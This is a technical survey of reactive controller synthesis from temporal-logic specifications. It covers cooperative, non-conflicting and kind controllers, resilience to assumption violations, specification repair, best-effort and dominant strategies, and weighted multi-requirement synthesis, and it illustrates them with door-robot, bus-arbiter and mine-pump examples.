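Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, analyzed 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation is common. They also compute a strategy that shows how the controller can force a violation of the assumptions, and a core, which is a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem. The core in the door example contains both assumptions, because the robot cannot force either one to fail without the other. The *Spectra* tools include these analyses and highlight the core in the editor.

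The test applies to the specification, so a failure does not show that the synthesized controller will succeed by making its assumptions false. In the robot software presented in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, the engineer can still use the controller after a failed test, and the controller goes through a separate audit.

### Cooperative mission plans

Ehlers and colleagues change the algorithm instead of the specification. They call a controller cooperative if it satisfies the specification and if, after every finite run, there are still future inputs for which all the assumptions hold. Because the controller satisfies the specification, the guarantees also hold for those inputs. A cooperative door robot may stand at T for a few steps but has to come back.

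Their first change to the algorithm forbids the controller from entering states in which the environment has no legal input left. The ordinary algorithm counts these states as won and finds them in the first round, so the controller may choose them over states that lead to its goal.

The second change adds two conditions to the fixpoint formula. Wherever the controller waits for an assumption to come true, a path must lead to its current goal or at least closer to it. From every winning state, there must also be a path inside the winning region to each of the environment's goals, which are the conditions that the liveness assumptions require infinitely often. The players may cooperate along these paths, so the conditions require only that progress remains possible.

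The finished controller cycles through the environment's goals as well as its own. It steers towards each of the environment's goals in turn and moves on to the next if the environment leads it away.

Requiring cooperation does not raise the worst-case complexity of synthesis, but it can make synthesis much slower in practice. Ehlers and colleagues tested a 32 by 32 maze with a door and a moving obstacle, which has about two million game states. Ordinary synthesis took 28 seconds and 205 MB of memory, while cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds and 590 MB. On an open 15 by 8 grid, ordinary synthesis took 0.8 seconds and cooperative synthesis took 1.3 seconds, but the ordinary controller often moved to trap the obstacle in a corner instead of heading for its goal.

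Some realizable specifications have no cooperative controller. This can happen when the environment is able to move into a state where it has no legal input. For these specifications, Ehlers and colleagues suggest using an ordinary controller and switching to cooperative behavior if the game reaches a state that allows it.

Another reason is that blocking may be the only way to win. The slow robot, for example, needs the door open for two steps in a row and cannot patrol if the door opens only every other step. If this robot starts inside, it can block the door by standing at T. The specification is therefore realizable, and ordinary synthesis returns a controller that blocks the door. Cooperative synthesis reports that no suitable controller exists, which is more useful because the engineer learns that the assumptions are too weak for the task.

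### Environmentally friendly synthesis

Majumdar and colleagues have a very similar requirement, that the controller be non-conflicting. This means that every finite run it produces has a continuation on which the environment's liveness assumptions hold.

An engineer cannot add this requirement to the specification as another LTL guarantee, because a single run does not show whether a controller meets it. Suppose the robot waits at I behind a door that never opens. If the door opened, one controller would cross, while another would step to T and stay there forever. As long as the door stays closed, both controllers produce the same run, but only the first is non-conflicting. With the second, the door can open at most once more, so the opening assumption is certain to fail.

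The algorithm therefore has to build the requirement into the game. It adds a fourth fixpoint to the usual three. For a single assumption GF A and a single goal GF G, the winning region is

νZ. μY. νX. μW. [ (G ∩ cpre(Z)) ∪ cpre(Y) ∪ (¬A ∩ condpre(W, X ∩ ¬A)) ].

The new operator condpre(W, V) gives the states from which some next step leads into W and the controller can ensure that the next state is in W or V. The controller may therefore still wait in states where A is false, but only if some path to progress remains.

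In the door example with goal O, W first contains the two O states. I-closed joins next, because the door may open and let the robot cross. T-closed joins only after I-closed, because the robot has to step back to I first. The controller always chooses moves that shorten the possible path to the goal, so it returns from T to I and waits there. The ordinary algorithm added I-closed and T-closed in the same round, so it did not order them this way.

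The method also needs the assumptions to be permissive in Nayak's sense. Otherwise the controller could do its task forever and still keep the environment from satisfying an assumption. The assumption that the door keeps opening is permissive, because the robot cannot keep changing sides unless it does. If an assumption is not permissive, Majumdar and colleagues add it to the controller's goals. This does not make the original implication harder to satisfy, because the controller has to meet its goals only on runs where all the assumptions hold.

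The number of symbolic steps is of the same order as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two algorithms on larger versions of their maze:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary controller | Time | Non-conflicting controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states | < 1 s | 46 states | < 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states | < 1 s | 1,401 states | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states | 21 s | 5,799 states | 201 s |
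| 63 × 2 | 397 states | < 1 s | 14,259 states | 32 s |

Every ordinary controller in this comparison won by blocking the other robot, which helps explain why they are so small. Majumdar and colleagues then let the other robot move two cells per step and jump over the controlled one, which made blocking impossible. For the maze of 3 by 20 cells, the ordinary controller grew from 64 to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. The times were 37 seconds for the ordinary controller and 163 seconds for the non-conflicting one. Most of the original difference in size therefore came from the ordinary controller not doing its task.

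A non-conflicting controller only has to leave the environment at least one way to satisfy the assumptions, and the real environment may be unable to use it. In the small maze, the controlled robot at one point occupies the middle passage and waits for the other robot to reach the upper right corner. If the other robot first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the controlled robot blocks its way, and both may wait forever. The engineer can avoid this only by including the battery in the model.

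Majumdar and colleagues leave open what to do when no non-conflicting controller exists, although they suggest looking for a controller that interferes as little as possible. Their algorithm handles only GR(1) specifications. An earlier procedure by Ehlers and colleagues handles full LTL and supports several levels of cooperation, but it takes doubly exponential time, and they consider it unsuitable for robots.

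### Kind controllers and jointly built components

*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) describes how to synthesize kind controllers, which do not prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where they could win by doing so. The paper also provides fast heuristics for detecting specifications that are not well-separated, so that an engineer can find the problem before synthesis. But a kind controller does not always exist. For the slow robot that starts inside, every winning controller has to block the door, so the engineer still needs to change the specification. A kind controller also cannot help when the environment breaks an assumption by itself, as when the door jams.

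If the environment is another component the engineer is building, an algorithm can construct both together. Bloem and colleagues discuss one such method, assume-guarantee synthesis. It looks for two components that together satisfy both specifications. Each component must also keep working with any replacement for the other that meets the other's specification.

In one example, component 1 must turn its signal on infinitely often, but never in two consecutive steps. Component 2 must repeat that signal one step later. If both follow a fixed schedule and turn their signals on every third step, they work together. But component 2 fails if component 1 is replaced with a version that turns its signal on every second step. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore rejects this pair and requires component 2 to read and copy the signal.

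This protection against replacement can make the problem unsolvable even when a working pair exists. Suppose component 2 must also never be off for two consecutive steps. It can work with a partner that switches on every second step, but component 1's specification also permits slower partners, with which no version of component 2 can satisfy its own specification.

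## Weakening assumptions so that guarantees survive more surprises

Assumptions can also fail through no fault of the controller, for example because a door jams. The implication from assumptions to guarantees is then true whatever the controller does next. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant each of two requests in the step in which it arrives, but must never grant both at once. The specification assumes that the two requests never arrive together. If they do so once, the system may ignore every later request. A synthesis tool that also tries to minimize circuit size may well produce such a system. A more sensible system would ignore one of the two simultaneous requests and keep granting later ones.

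The stricter reading in GR(1) doesn't solve this, because the controller has to obey its safety rules only until the environment breaks its own. If the door opens while the robot is at T, the blocking assumption has failed. The robot may then stop patrolling, or even drive into a closed door.

Before deployment, engineers can synthesize a controller that relies on weaker assumptions about the environment or copes better when its assumptions fail. If the environment later violates an assumption, they can revise the specification to allow that behavior and synthesize a new controller.

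### Tolerating more violations by design

The simplest precaution is to delete assumptions that the controller does not need. The engineer can delete the blocking assumption because the patrol task is realizable without it. The robot then has to patrol even if the door sometimes opens while the robot is at T, and it can no longer win by blocking the door. But Bloem and colleagues expect deleting assumptions to work only rarely, since engineers typically add them only when needed.

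Often the controller needs only part of an assumption. Topcu, Ozay and colleagues (2012), in *On Synthesizing Robust Discrete Controllers under Modeling Uncertainty*, look for controllers that also tolerate transitions missing from the engineer's model. Their method weakens the safety assumptions in much smaller steps than a person would. Suppose the robot starts at T behind a closed door and must never be inside while the door is open. A cautious engineer might assume that whenever the robot is inside, the door stays closed in the next step. The robot needs this only at T, so the assumption can be weakened to the blocking assumption, and the controller then tolerates a door that opens while the robot is at I. If the original specification is in GR(1), the modified one is too, so the usual algorithm still applies.

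Some assumption violations are harmless if they are rare. *Resilience to intermittent assumption violations in reactive synthesis* (Ehlers and Topcu, 2014) describes how to synthesize k-resilient controllers. Such a controller satisfies its guarantees if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover.

For example, let k = 1 and suppose the robot spends the night inside, and the engineer assumes that the door stays closed. An alarm counts the steps in which the door is open and sounds when the count reaches 2. The robot resets the count to 0 whenever it is at T and the door is closed. The guarantee is that the alarm never sounds. The table compares a robot that always stays at I with one that goes to T in the first step with the door closed after each violation.

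| Step | Door | Count if the robot stays at I | Position of the resilient robot | Its count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | 0 | I | 0 |
| 1 | open | 1 | I | 1 |
| 2 | closed | 1 | T | 0 |
| 3 | closed | 1 | I | 0 |
| 4 | open | 2 (alarm) | I | 1 |
| 5 | closed | 2 | T | 0 |

Both robots satisfy the original specification, because the count stays at 0 if the door never opens. But two violations set off the alarm for the first robot, even if they are hours apart. The second robot is 1-resilient and needs only one step with the door closed to recover. No controller is 2-resilient here, because the door can be open in two consecutive steps, and the robot cannot reset the count in between.

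If a specification has several assumptions, tolerating violations of one can make it impossible to tolerate violations of another. Ehlers and Topcu's method then shows the engineer all the Pareto-optimal trade-offs, where tolerating more violations of one assumption would require tolerating fewer of another.

Another approach is to synthesize an ordinary controller and then add recovery transitions. These define how it reacts to a violation wherever some reaction would still let it satisfy all its guarantees, provided that the environment goes back to obeying the assumptions. However, the controller does not prepare for violations. Suppose again that the robot must never be inside while the door is open, but that it starts at I and the engineer assumes that the door stays closed. An ordinary controller may move the robot to T. If the door opens while the robot is at I, a recovery transition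 can take it to O, but if the door opens while it is at T, no reaction can satisfy the guarantee, so a resilient controller would keep the robot at I.

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, compute strategies that withstand as many disturbances as possible. These strategies need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies, and computing them adds only a polynomial overhead.

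### Keeping failures in proportion

Weakening the assumptions enlarges the set of environment behaviors under which all the guarantees hold. Outside this set, some guarantees may have to fail, and robust synthesis is designed to limit how badly they fail. It measures how severely the environment breaks its assumptions and how severely the controller breaks its guarantees, then searches for a controller that minimizes the worst-case ratio of guarantee violation to assumption violation.

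For safety properties, a natural measure is to count the steps in which a violation occurs. In the example with two requests, a controller that ignores one request whenever both arrive violates its guarantee in exactly as many steps as the environment violates its assumption. A controller that stops responding after the first violation can fail in any number of steps.

*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) uses a coarser standard. If the environment violates its safety assumptions finitely often, the controller may violate its safety guarantees only finitely often. Any violation could be the last, so the controller has to return to normal after each one. The liveness assumptions still have to hold throughout.

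Liveness properties do not fail at any particular step, so counting steps does not work for them, but we can count how many properties fail. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* uses the example of philosophers who sit around a table and share chopsticks with their neighbors, while a scheduler decides who eats. The scheduler must ensure that neighbors never eat at the same time, that anyone who is eating continues until they are no longer hungry, and that every hungry philosopher eventually eats. The specification assumes that each philosopher who eats eventually stops being hungry.

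Suppose one of five philosophers keeps eating and stays hungry forever. The scheduler cannot interrupt this philosopher, because they might still lose their appetite later, and then the scheduler would have broken a guarantee even though every assumption held. The two neighbors therefore never eat again, but the other two philosophers can still take turns. With one assumption broken, a good scheduler fails to meet only two guarantees, while the plain implication would allow it to let everyone else starve.

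Robust synthesis still produces controllers designed only for the worst case. Bloem and colleagues point out that such a controller can do less than it could when the environment is more cooperative.

### Taking advantage of an easier environment

Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, address this problem with robust LTL, a version of LTL that Tabuada and Neider introduced. It has five truth values instead of two. From best to worst, the value of "always p" depends on whether p holds

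1. in every step,
2. in all but finitely many steps,
3. in infinitely many steps,
4. in at least one step, or
5. in no step.

An implication gets the best value if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's. For example, suppose a specification assumes that a sensor always works and guarantees that a robot always stays in its lane. If the sensor fails only finitely often, the robot may leave its lane only finitely often.

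Earlier synthesis methods for this logic find a strategy that achieves a given value in the worst case, but that strategy need not do better when it can. Suppose the door robot starts outside and its specification requires it to always be at I. The door may never open, so the robot can guarantee only the worst value. Every strategy guarantees that much, including one that keeps the robot outside when the door opens. After every finite history, an adaptive strategy achieves the best value that can still be guaranteed. With such a strategy, the robot crosses when the door opens and then stays inside, which gives the second-best value.

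Nayak and colleagues compute such a strategy by building and solving a separate parity game for each truth value. At runtime, the controller tracks its position in all the games and follows the winning strategy for the highest value it can currently guarantee. They call a move by the environment bad if it raises this value, as opening the door does. Since there are only five values, the environment can make at most four bad moves against an adaptive strategy.

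Adaptive strategies take advantage of the environment's bad moves but don't try to make them more likely. Suppose the robot could also wait in a side room from which it can never return to the door. An adaptive strategy may send it there, because the robot could guarantee only the worst value anyway. Strongly adaptive strategies also give the environment as many useful opportunities for bad moves as possible, so the robot would wait at the door. Strongly adaptive strategies don't exist in every game, but an algorithm can decide whether one exists and compute it. Computing either kind takes doubly exponential time, like ordinary LTL synthesis. Nayak's thesis extends robust semantics to branching-time logics, which describe many possible futures at once, to reason about partial violations of assumptions about the plant.

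### Repairing a specification after a violation

An assumption violation at runtime is new evidence about the environment. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) uses symbolic learning to weaken the assumptions enough to allow what happened. If the specification is then unrealizable, the method weakens the guarantees too. It found a realizable specification in almost all the benchmark cases. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) likewise relaxes violated safety assumptions while a robot carries out its task.

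*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, extends the work of Buckworth and colleagues by searching for many repairs and comparing them. The search goes as follows:

1. Find the assumptions that the observed trace violates.
2. Weaken each one until the trace satisfies it.
3. Check whether the original guarantees are realizable under the new assumptions. If they are, stop.
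4. Otherwise, extract finite plays from a counterstrategy, weaken the guarantees until these plays no longer violate them, and check again. Repeat this step as often as necessary.

The search always ends, because there are only finitely many weaker specifications that differ in meaning, and a specification without guarantees is always realizable.

The method can weaken a rule of the form G(A → B) in three ways. The table shows each one applied to the blocking assumption, after a violation in which the door opened while the robot was at T.

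| Change | New rule | Example: whenever the robot is at T … |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | G(A ∧ C → B) | … at night, the door is closed in the next step |
| Add an alternative | G(A → B ∨ C) | … the door is closed in the next step or a warning light is on |
| Allow a delay | G(A → F B) | … the door is closed in some later step |

If the rule has no condition A, the third change turns G B into GF B. Georgescu and colleagues added this change after analyzing the bus arbiter.

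### The bus arbiter, checked by hand

The arbiter has two masters. Master 1 requests the bus with r₁ and receives it with g₁, and master 2 does the same with r₂ and g₂. A user can lock the bus by turning off the input a, which stands for "active". There are four guarantees. Two of them, one per master, say that every request is eventually granted. The other two say that no grants occur while the bus is inactive and that the two masters never receive grants at the same time. The original assumption is G a, meaning that the bus is always active. The observed trace is a single step in which the bus is inactive and neither master requests it.

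The method of Buckworth and colleagues drops both the assumption and the rule against grants on an inactive bus. Georgescu and colleagues propose two other repairs and report that each of them preserves all four guarantees:

- G((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a): the bus is active whenever the arbiter gives a grant.
- GF a: the bus is active infinitely often.

To test them, suppose master 1 requests the bus in step 0 and the user keeps it inactive forever.

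Under the first repair, an arbiter that never gives a grant loses. With no grants, the assumption holds, but the request is never answered. The only alternative is to give a grant while the bus is inactive, which makes the assumption false but also breaks the rule against such grants. The assumption and the rule are the same formula, because "if there is a grant, the bus is active" is equivalent to "if the bus is inactive, there is no grant". The repair therefore assumes something that only the controller can ensure, and it never requires the user to unlock the bus.

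The arbiter can therefore meet the first repair only by breaking the assumption, which works only under the plain implication. Georgescu and colleagues use the strict reading, which makes the first repair unrealizable because the first grant on the inactive bus breaks a safety rule when the environment has broken none in any earlier step.

The second repair passes the test. If the bus stays inactive forever, the user has broken the assumption, so the arbiter does not have to answer the request. It still must not give grants while the bus is inactive, because no safety assumption has failed. If the bus keeps becoming active, the arbiter can serve waiting masters in turn each time it does. The arbiter cannot influence a, so it can't make this assumption false.

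For the arbiter, the tool actually returns GF a together with a second assumption, that nobody requests the bus and the arbiter gives no grants while the bus is inactive. The second assumption fits the observed trace, which contained no requests, but it is unnecessary because GF a alone is a sound repair. A master could easily request the bus while it is locked, which would violate the second assumption. The arbiter could then do anything, including giving grants on a locked bus, so the original problem returns.

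### Five case studies

Georgescu and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and then, if necessary, as few guarantees as possible. The baseline chooses which guarantees to delete by computing all the unrealizable cores with Punch. They note that Punch's implementation sometimes returns non-minimal cores.

| Case | Violated assumption | Guarantees after deletion | Guarantees after learned weakening | Specifications explored |
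|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | The bus is always active | One lost | All kept | 831 |
| Lift | Passengers never press all three buttons at once | All kept | All kept | 21 |
| Mine pump | Methane and high water never occur together | One lost | One weakened | 4,571 |
| One traffic light | A car leaves after a green light | One lost | All kept | 12 |
| Two traffic lights | Cars wait at a red light | All kept | All kept | 21 |

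The single traffic light example shows the method at its best. In the trace, a car stays at a green light while police are present. The method learns the assumptions that a car leaves in the step after a green light if there are no police, and that otherwise it leaves eventually. These assumptions preserve the guarantee that the road is clear infinitely often, which the baseline has to delete.

The results for the mine pump are less convincing. The pump must be on in the step after high water and off in the step after methane, because running it in methane could cause an explosion. These rules conflict if methane and high water occur together. Georgescu and colleagues describe a sensible repair that requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

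Their tool found a different one. The results summary lists the guarantees as unchanged, but the full specification in the appendix contains a weaker methane rule. The pump may now be on in the step after methane if methane and high water are both present in that step, but it must eventually be off. The new assumption is that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is on.

This repair fails a similar test by hand. Suppose methane and high water appear together and both are gone in the next step. If the pump was off when they appeared, the water rule requires it to be on in that next step and the methane rule requires it to be off. The environment has met all its assumptions, so the controller loses. The controller can satisfy the repaired specification only by switching the pump on as soon as methane and high water appear together, which makes the new assumption false.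 But that starts the pump in methane, which the original rule was meant to prevent. The method misses this because it checks only realizability.

### Should a repair keep the assumption strong?

When two repairs preserve the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the stronger assumptions, contrary to the usual preference for weak ones. They argue that one trace reveals little about the environment. If two weakenings both allow the trace and the engineer picks one, a later trace may violate the chosen assumption but not the other. The engineer then has to weaken the assumption further, perhaps enough to have to drop a guarantee, which the other choice would have avoided. They therefore combine all the weakened assumptions they find and give up only what each new trace contradicts.

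This makes sense when there are several incomparable ways to weaken an assumption, but it is less convincing when the controller does not need the assumption at all. For the lift, the baseline and the learned repair both keep every guarantee. The baseline deletes the assumption about the buttons, while the learned repair assumes that passengers press all three buttons at once only while the lift is at floor 1. Georgescu and colleagues count the learned repair as better because its assumption is stronger. But if passengers press all three buttons at once while the lift is at floor 2, the learned repair no longer guarantees anything, while the baseline's controller continues to work because it has no assumption about the buttons to violate. The same is true of the two traffic lights, where deletion also preserves every guarantee.

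Keeping assumptions strong would be less risky if a new repair were available immediately after each violation, but Georgescu and colleagues say their search for repairs is too slow to use at runtime. They suggest predicting likely violations and computing the repairs in advance. An engineer who can predict a violation could also allow for it in the original specification, so a separate repair is worth preparing mainly when doing that would mean giving up a guarantee.

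## Choosing actions when the worst case cannot be won

A controller is in a losing state if no strategy from there satisfies the specification against every environment behavior. The controller starts in a losing state if the specification is unrealizable, and it can enter one later if the environment breaks an assumption. Ordinary synthesis cannot help choose among strategies in a losing state, because it checks only whether a strategy succeeds against every behavior, and none does.

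Suppose the door robot starts outside and only has to reach I once, and we assume nothing about the door. If the door stays closed forever, the robot fails whatever it does. By the ordinary standard, a robot that crosses as soon as the door opens is therefore no better than one that never moves.

*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (Faella, 2008) gives two reasons to prefer the robot that crosses. First, the environment may behave randomly or even helpfully, rather than as an opponent. Second, the model may allow the environment moves that it cannot make in reality. In either case, a strategy that keeps trying can succeed from a state that is losing in theory.

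### Dominance

One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The table compares a robot that checks the door at every step with one that checks it only at even steps. Each crosses if it finds the door open.

| Door | Checks every step | Checks even steps only |
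|---|---|---|
| Never opens | Fails | Fails |
| Opens only in step 3 | Reaches I | Fails |
| Opens only in step 4 | Reaches I | Reaches I |

Dominance must hold for every environment behavior, so three examples don't prove it, but a short general argument does. Until the door first opens, both robots are outside, so the environment cannot treat them differently. When it opens, the robot that checks at every step crosses, so it succeeds whenever the other robot does.

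Often neither of two strategies dominates the other. For the robot that has to wait at one of two distant doors, A or B, each door is the better choice when only that door works. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin point out in *Best-Effort Synthesis* that an assumption can settle such cases. If the engineer assumes that A works, waiting at A dominates waiting at B, because the behaviors in which A is jammed are excluded.

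Bloem and colleagues illustrate Faella's idea with the specification GF(o ∧ X i), where o is an output and i is an input. It holds if, infinitely often, the controller turns o on and the environment turns i on one step later. No controller can force this, because the environment can keep i off. But always keeping o on dominates never turning it on, because it succeeds against some environments, while never turning o on fails against all of them.

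But dominance does not determine how often the controller should turn o on. Turning it on once every thousand steps is also admissible, because some environment might turn i on only after o has been off for a long time, and a controller that always keeps o on fails against it.

Faella proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets two conditions after every history it can produce:

- If the controller can force success from there, the strategy does so.
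- If success is still possible with the environment's help, the strategy keeps it possible.

If a strategy violates one of these conditions after some history, changing only what it does from then on gives a strategy that dominates it. Conversely, suppose that f meets both conditions, but g succeeds against some environment that defeats f. When f and g first choose different outputs, the controller cannot force success, or f would have succeeded. So there is another environment that behaves the same way up to that point, then makes g fail after g's output and lets f succeed after f's, which means g does not dominate f.

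### Best-effort synthesis

Aminof and colleagues call admissible strategies "best-effort" and compute them for a goal φ under an assumption E about the environment. They compare strategies only against environments that satisfy E whatever the controller does. Looking instead for a best-effort strategy for the implication E → φ can give absurd results.

In one example, the droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship and can lift 30 kilograms per step. Its captors will dismantle it if it stops loading while boxes remain, or if any remain when the ship has to leave. It will be rescued two steps after it sees Luke Skywalker, and its goal is to survive until then. Refusing to load is fatal under these assumptions, so a best-effort strategy keeps loading.

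Environments that break the rules also count when comparing strategies for the implication. One such environment starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If the droid refuses to load, the captors spare it, which makes the assumption false and the implication true. If the droid loads, the ship has to leave at once and the captors dismantle the droid. No strategy that starts by loading can therefore dominate one that starts by refusing. As a result, a best-effort strategy for the implication may guarantee that the droid is dismantled in every environment that follows the rules.

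The algorithm of Aminof and colleagues avoids this by solving several games on the same graph:

1. Build deterministic automata from E and φ and combine them into one game graph.
2. Solve the ordinary game for E → φ, which gives a winning region and a winning strategy.
3. Find the states from which the environment can still ensure E, and exclude environment moves that leave this set.
4. In the restricted game, find a strategy that achieves both E and φ if the environment cooperates.
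5. Use the winning strategy inside the winning region and the cooperative strategy everywhere else.

If the building has a side room with no way back to the door, the cooperative strategy keeps the robot out of that room. The robot waits at the door and crosses when it can. If the environment's cooperation brings the controller into the winning region, the controller switches to the winning strategy and no longer needs that cooperation.

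A best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by repeatedly improving an arbitrary strategy. Each history has one of three values: "winning" if the controller can force success from there, "losing" if success has become impossible, and "pending" otherwise. If the current strategy achieves less than the best possible value after some history, the proof replaces the strategy's behavior from that point on with behavior that achieves it. Repeating this for other histories produces a sequence of strategies. The limit of the sequence achieves the best possible value after every history it can produce, so it is best-effort.

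The argument depends on having only three values. With numerical payoffs, there may always be a slightly better strategy. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it waits before docking, but nothing if it never docks. Whatever step it chooses, docking one step later is better, so every strategy that docks is dominated, and never docking is worse. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) shows that some games with numerical payoffs have no admissible strategy.

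### What best effort costs

Best-effort synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis. It is at least as hard because, when a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so an algorithm for best-effort synthesis also solves the ordinary problem. It is no harder because building the game graph already takes doubly exponential time, and the additional games do not raise this bound. The best previously known upper bound was quadruply exponential. If a planning domain describes the environment, the time is doubly exponential in the size of the goal but singly exponential in the size of the domain, according to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025).

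In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) timed best-effort synthesis on a counter game. In each step, the environment may request that a binary counter go up by one, and the controller grants or ignores the request. The controller's goal is to get every bit to 1, assuming the environment eventually makes at least K requests in a row. They tried counters of up to 10 bits, with K from 1 to 10, and could solve the game for up to 8 bits. At 8 bits, building the automata took most of the total time, and the cooperative game took less than 10%.

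The fastest version of best-effort synthesis was sometimes faster than ordinary synthesis, because it builds separate automata for the assumption and the goal instead of one for the whole implication. If the counter starts at zero, an 8-bit game needs 255 increments, but the assumption guarantees at most 10. Ordinary synthesis then reports only that the specification is unrealizable, while best-effort synthesis returns a controller that can still reach the goal if enough requests arrive. These results come from a single family of games, and other specifications may behave differently.

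### Dominant strategies

Damm and Finkbeiner use a stronger notion, dominance, in *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems*. A dominant strategy fails only on input sequences for which every other strategy would also fail. For the robot that has to reach I, crossing at the first opportunity is dominant.

A dominant strategy need not exist. Damm and Finkbeiner give a specification in which the controller must turn an output on in the first step if and only if an input is on in the second step. The controller must choose before seeing that input, so for either choice there is an input sequence on which the other would have succeeded. Both choices are therefore admissible, but neither is dominant. The two terms have different meanings, although Bloem and colleagues treat them as synonyms.

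The specification GF(o ∧ X i) shows another difference. The strategy that always keeps o on is dominant, because on any fixed input sequence it succeeds if any other strategy does. However, it does not dominate the strategy that turns o on once every thousand steps, because that comparison includes environments whose inputs depend on o.

Not every specification has a weakest sufficient environment assumption. Damm and Finkbeiner proved that a unique one exists exactly when the specification has a dominant strategy. The assumption then consists of all input sequences on which that strategy succeeds. Checking whether a dominant strategy exists, and computing one, takes doubly exponential time.

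Damm and Finkbeiner want dominant strategies mainly for systems of several components, so that an algorithm can build the components one at a time. This works for safety properties because combining dominant strategies for the components gives a dominant strategy for the whole system. It can fail for liveness properties, and Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, give an example with two components that must each eventually send a message. Each component has a dominant strategy of waiting for the other's message before sending its own, because if that message never comes, the specification fails anyway. But if both components wait, neither ever sends its message, and the specification fails.

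Finkbeiner and Passing's solution is "delay-dominance", which also compares how quickly strategies make progress. Whenever a delay-dominant strategy takes a step without progress, every alternative must eventually do so too. This rules out needless waiting and, for many specifications, makes it safe to combine components. Some realizable specifications have no delay-dominant strategy, but Finkbeiner and Passing found this rare in practice.

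### Satisfying as many requirements as possible

Best-effort strategies treat the goal as a single requirement. If a specification has five requirements and the controller cannot satisfy them all, satisfying four counts as failure, just like satisfying none. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, instead give each requirement a weight and look for a strategy that achieves a high total. They define three versions of this problem:

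- **Max-guarantee synthesis** chooses a fixed set of requirements in advance. It finds the set with the highest total weight that one strategy can satisfy against every environment behavior.
- **Max-observation synthesis** adds up the weights of the requirements that a run actually satisfies, and maximizes this total for the worst run. Different runs may satisfy different requirements.
- **Incremental max-observation synthesis** does the same after every history, so it raises the total when the environment makes that possible.

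Their example is a robot that should visit five rooms of equal value. One path leads to Room 1 and the other to a switch, where the environment sends the robot towards either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. The environment also controls a door through which the robot can go from Room 2 to Rooms 4 and 5 instead of to Room 3.

| Version | Path | Rooms visited |
|---|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | To Room 1 | 1 |
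| Max-observation | To the switch | 2 and 3, or 4 and 5 |
| Incremental max-observation | To the switch | The same, but 2, 4 and 5 if the door is open |

Under max-guarantee synthesis, the robot avoids the switch because it could not guarantee visiting any particular room on that path. But if the door were always open, the robot could reach Rooms 4 and 5 from either side of the switch, so max-guarantee synthesis would guarantee those two. Under plain max-observation synthesis, the robot may ignore an open door, because a run on the other side of the switch visits only two rooms anyway, so visiting a third would not improve the worst case.

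To compute a max-observation strategy, the algorithm combines the automata for all the requirements into one game graph. For each possible total v, the target is the set of states in which the values of the satisfied requirements add up to at least v. The algorithm solves a reachability game for each total, from the highest down, until it finds one that the controller can win from the initial state. The incremental version also records the best total that the controller can ensure from each state. It can reuse the winning region for one total as part of the target for the next, which makes its running time linear in the size of the graph.

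Cao and colleagues tested the methods on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the synthesis competition, with a time limit of 300 seconds. Each specification was a conjunction of 2 to 50 requirements.

| Method | Solved, of 1,145 |
|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | 1,060 |
| Max-observation | 1,005 |
| Incremental, by extending max-observation | 1,006 |
| Incremental, reusing winning regions | 1,008 |

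The reported overhead of extending max-observation to the incremental version is minor, though no percentage is given, and some cases ran faster. This overhead is relative to the other new methods, not to ordinary synthesis. Max-guarantee synthesis was clearly faster on some specifications because it can work with smaller sets of requirements. Max-observation targets can be complicated. For example, there are 4,845 ways to choose which 16 of 20 requirements to satisfy.

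Max-observation synthesis ensured a higher total than max-guarantee synthesis on only 16 specifications. On the other specifications that both methods could solve, choosing in advance which requirements to satisfy did not lower the total. The benefit of max-observation therefore seems rare on these benchmarks, although they were not designed to test it.

No version guarantees that all requirements will hold, and with max-observation synthesis the engineer also doesn't know in advance which ones will. This is dangerous if one of them is a safety rule, because the controller may break it to visit two more rooms. The engineer can prevent this by combining the methods, so that the controller must guarantee a chosen set of requirements while maximizing the total. "Good-enough" synthesis, which Finkbeiner and Passing discuss, similarly lets the engineer mark some requirements as strong, which the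 controller must satisfy even if it cannot satisfy the rest.

### Random environments

A Markov decision process models the environment as random instead of adversarial. Each of the environment's moves has a known probability, and the controller maximizes the probability of success. If a fair coin controls the door, the patrolling robot succeeds with probability one, even without the assumption about the door opening.

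The engineer loses the guarantee against behaviors that have probability zero, such as a door that never opens. Suppose the building also has an entrance that is always open. Using that entrance and waiting at the random door both get the robot inside with probability one, so both are optimal, but only the open entrance works against every behavior. Faella gives a game of this kind and concludes that optimality against a random environment is not enough, because an optimal strategy may fail to win from a winning state.

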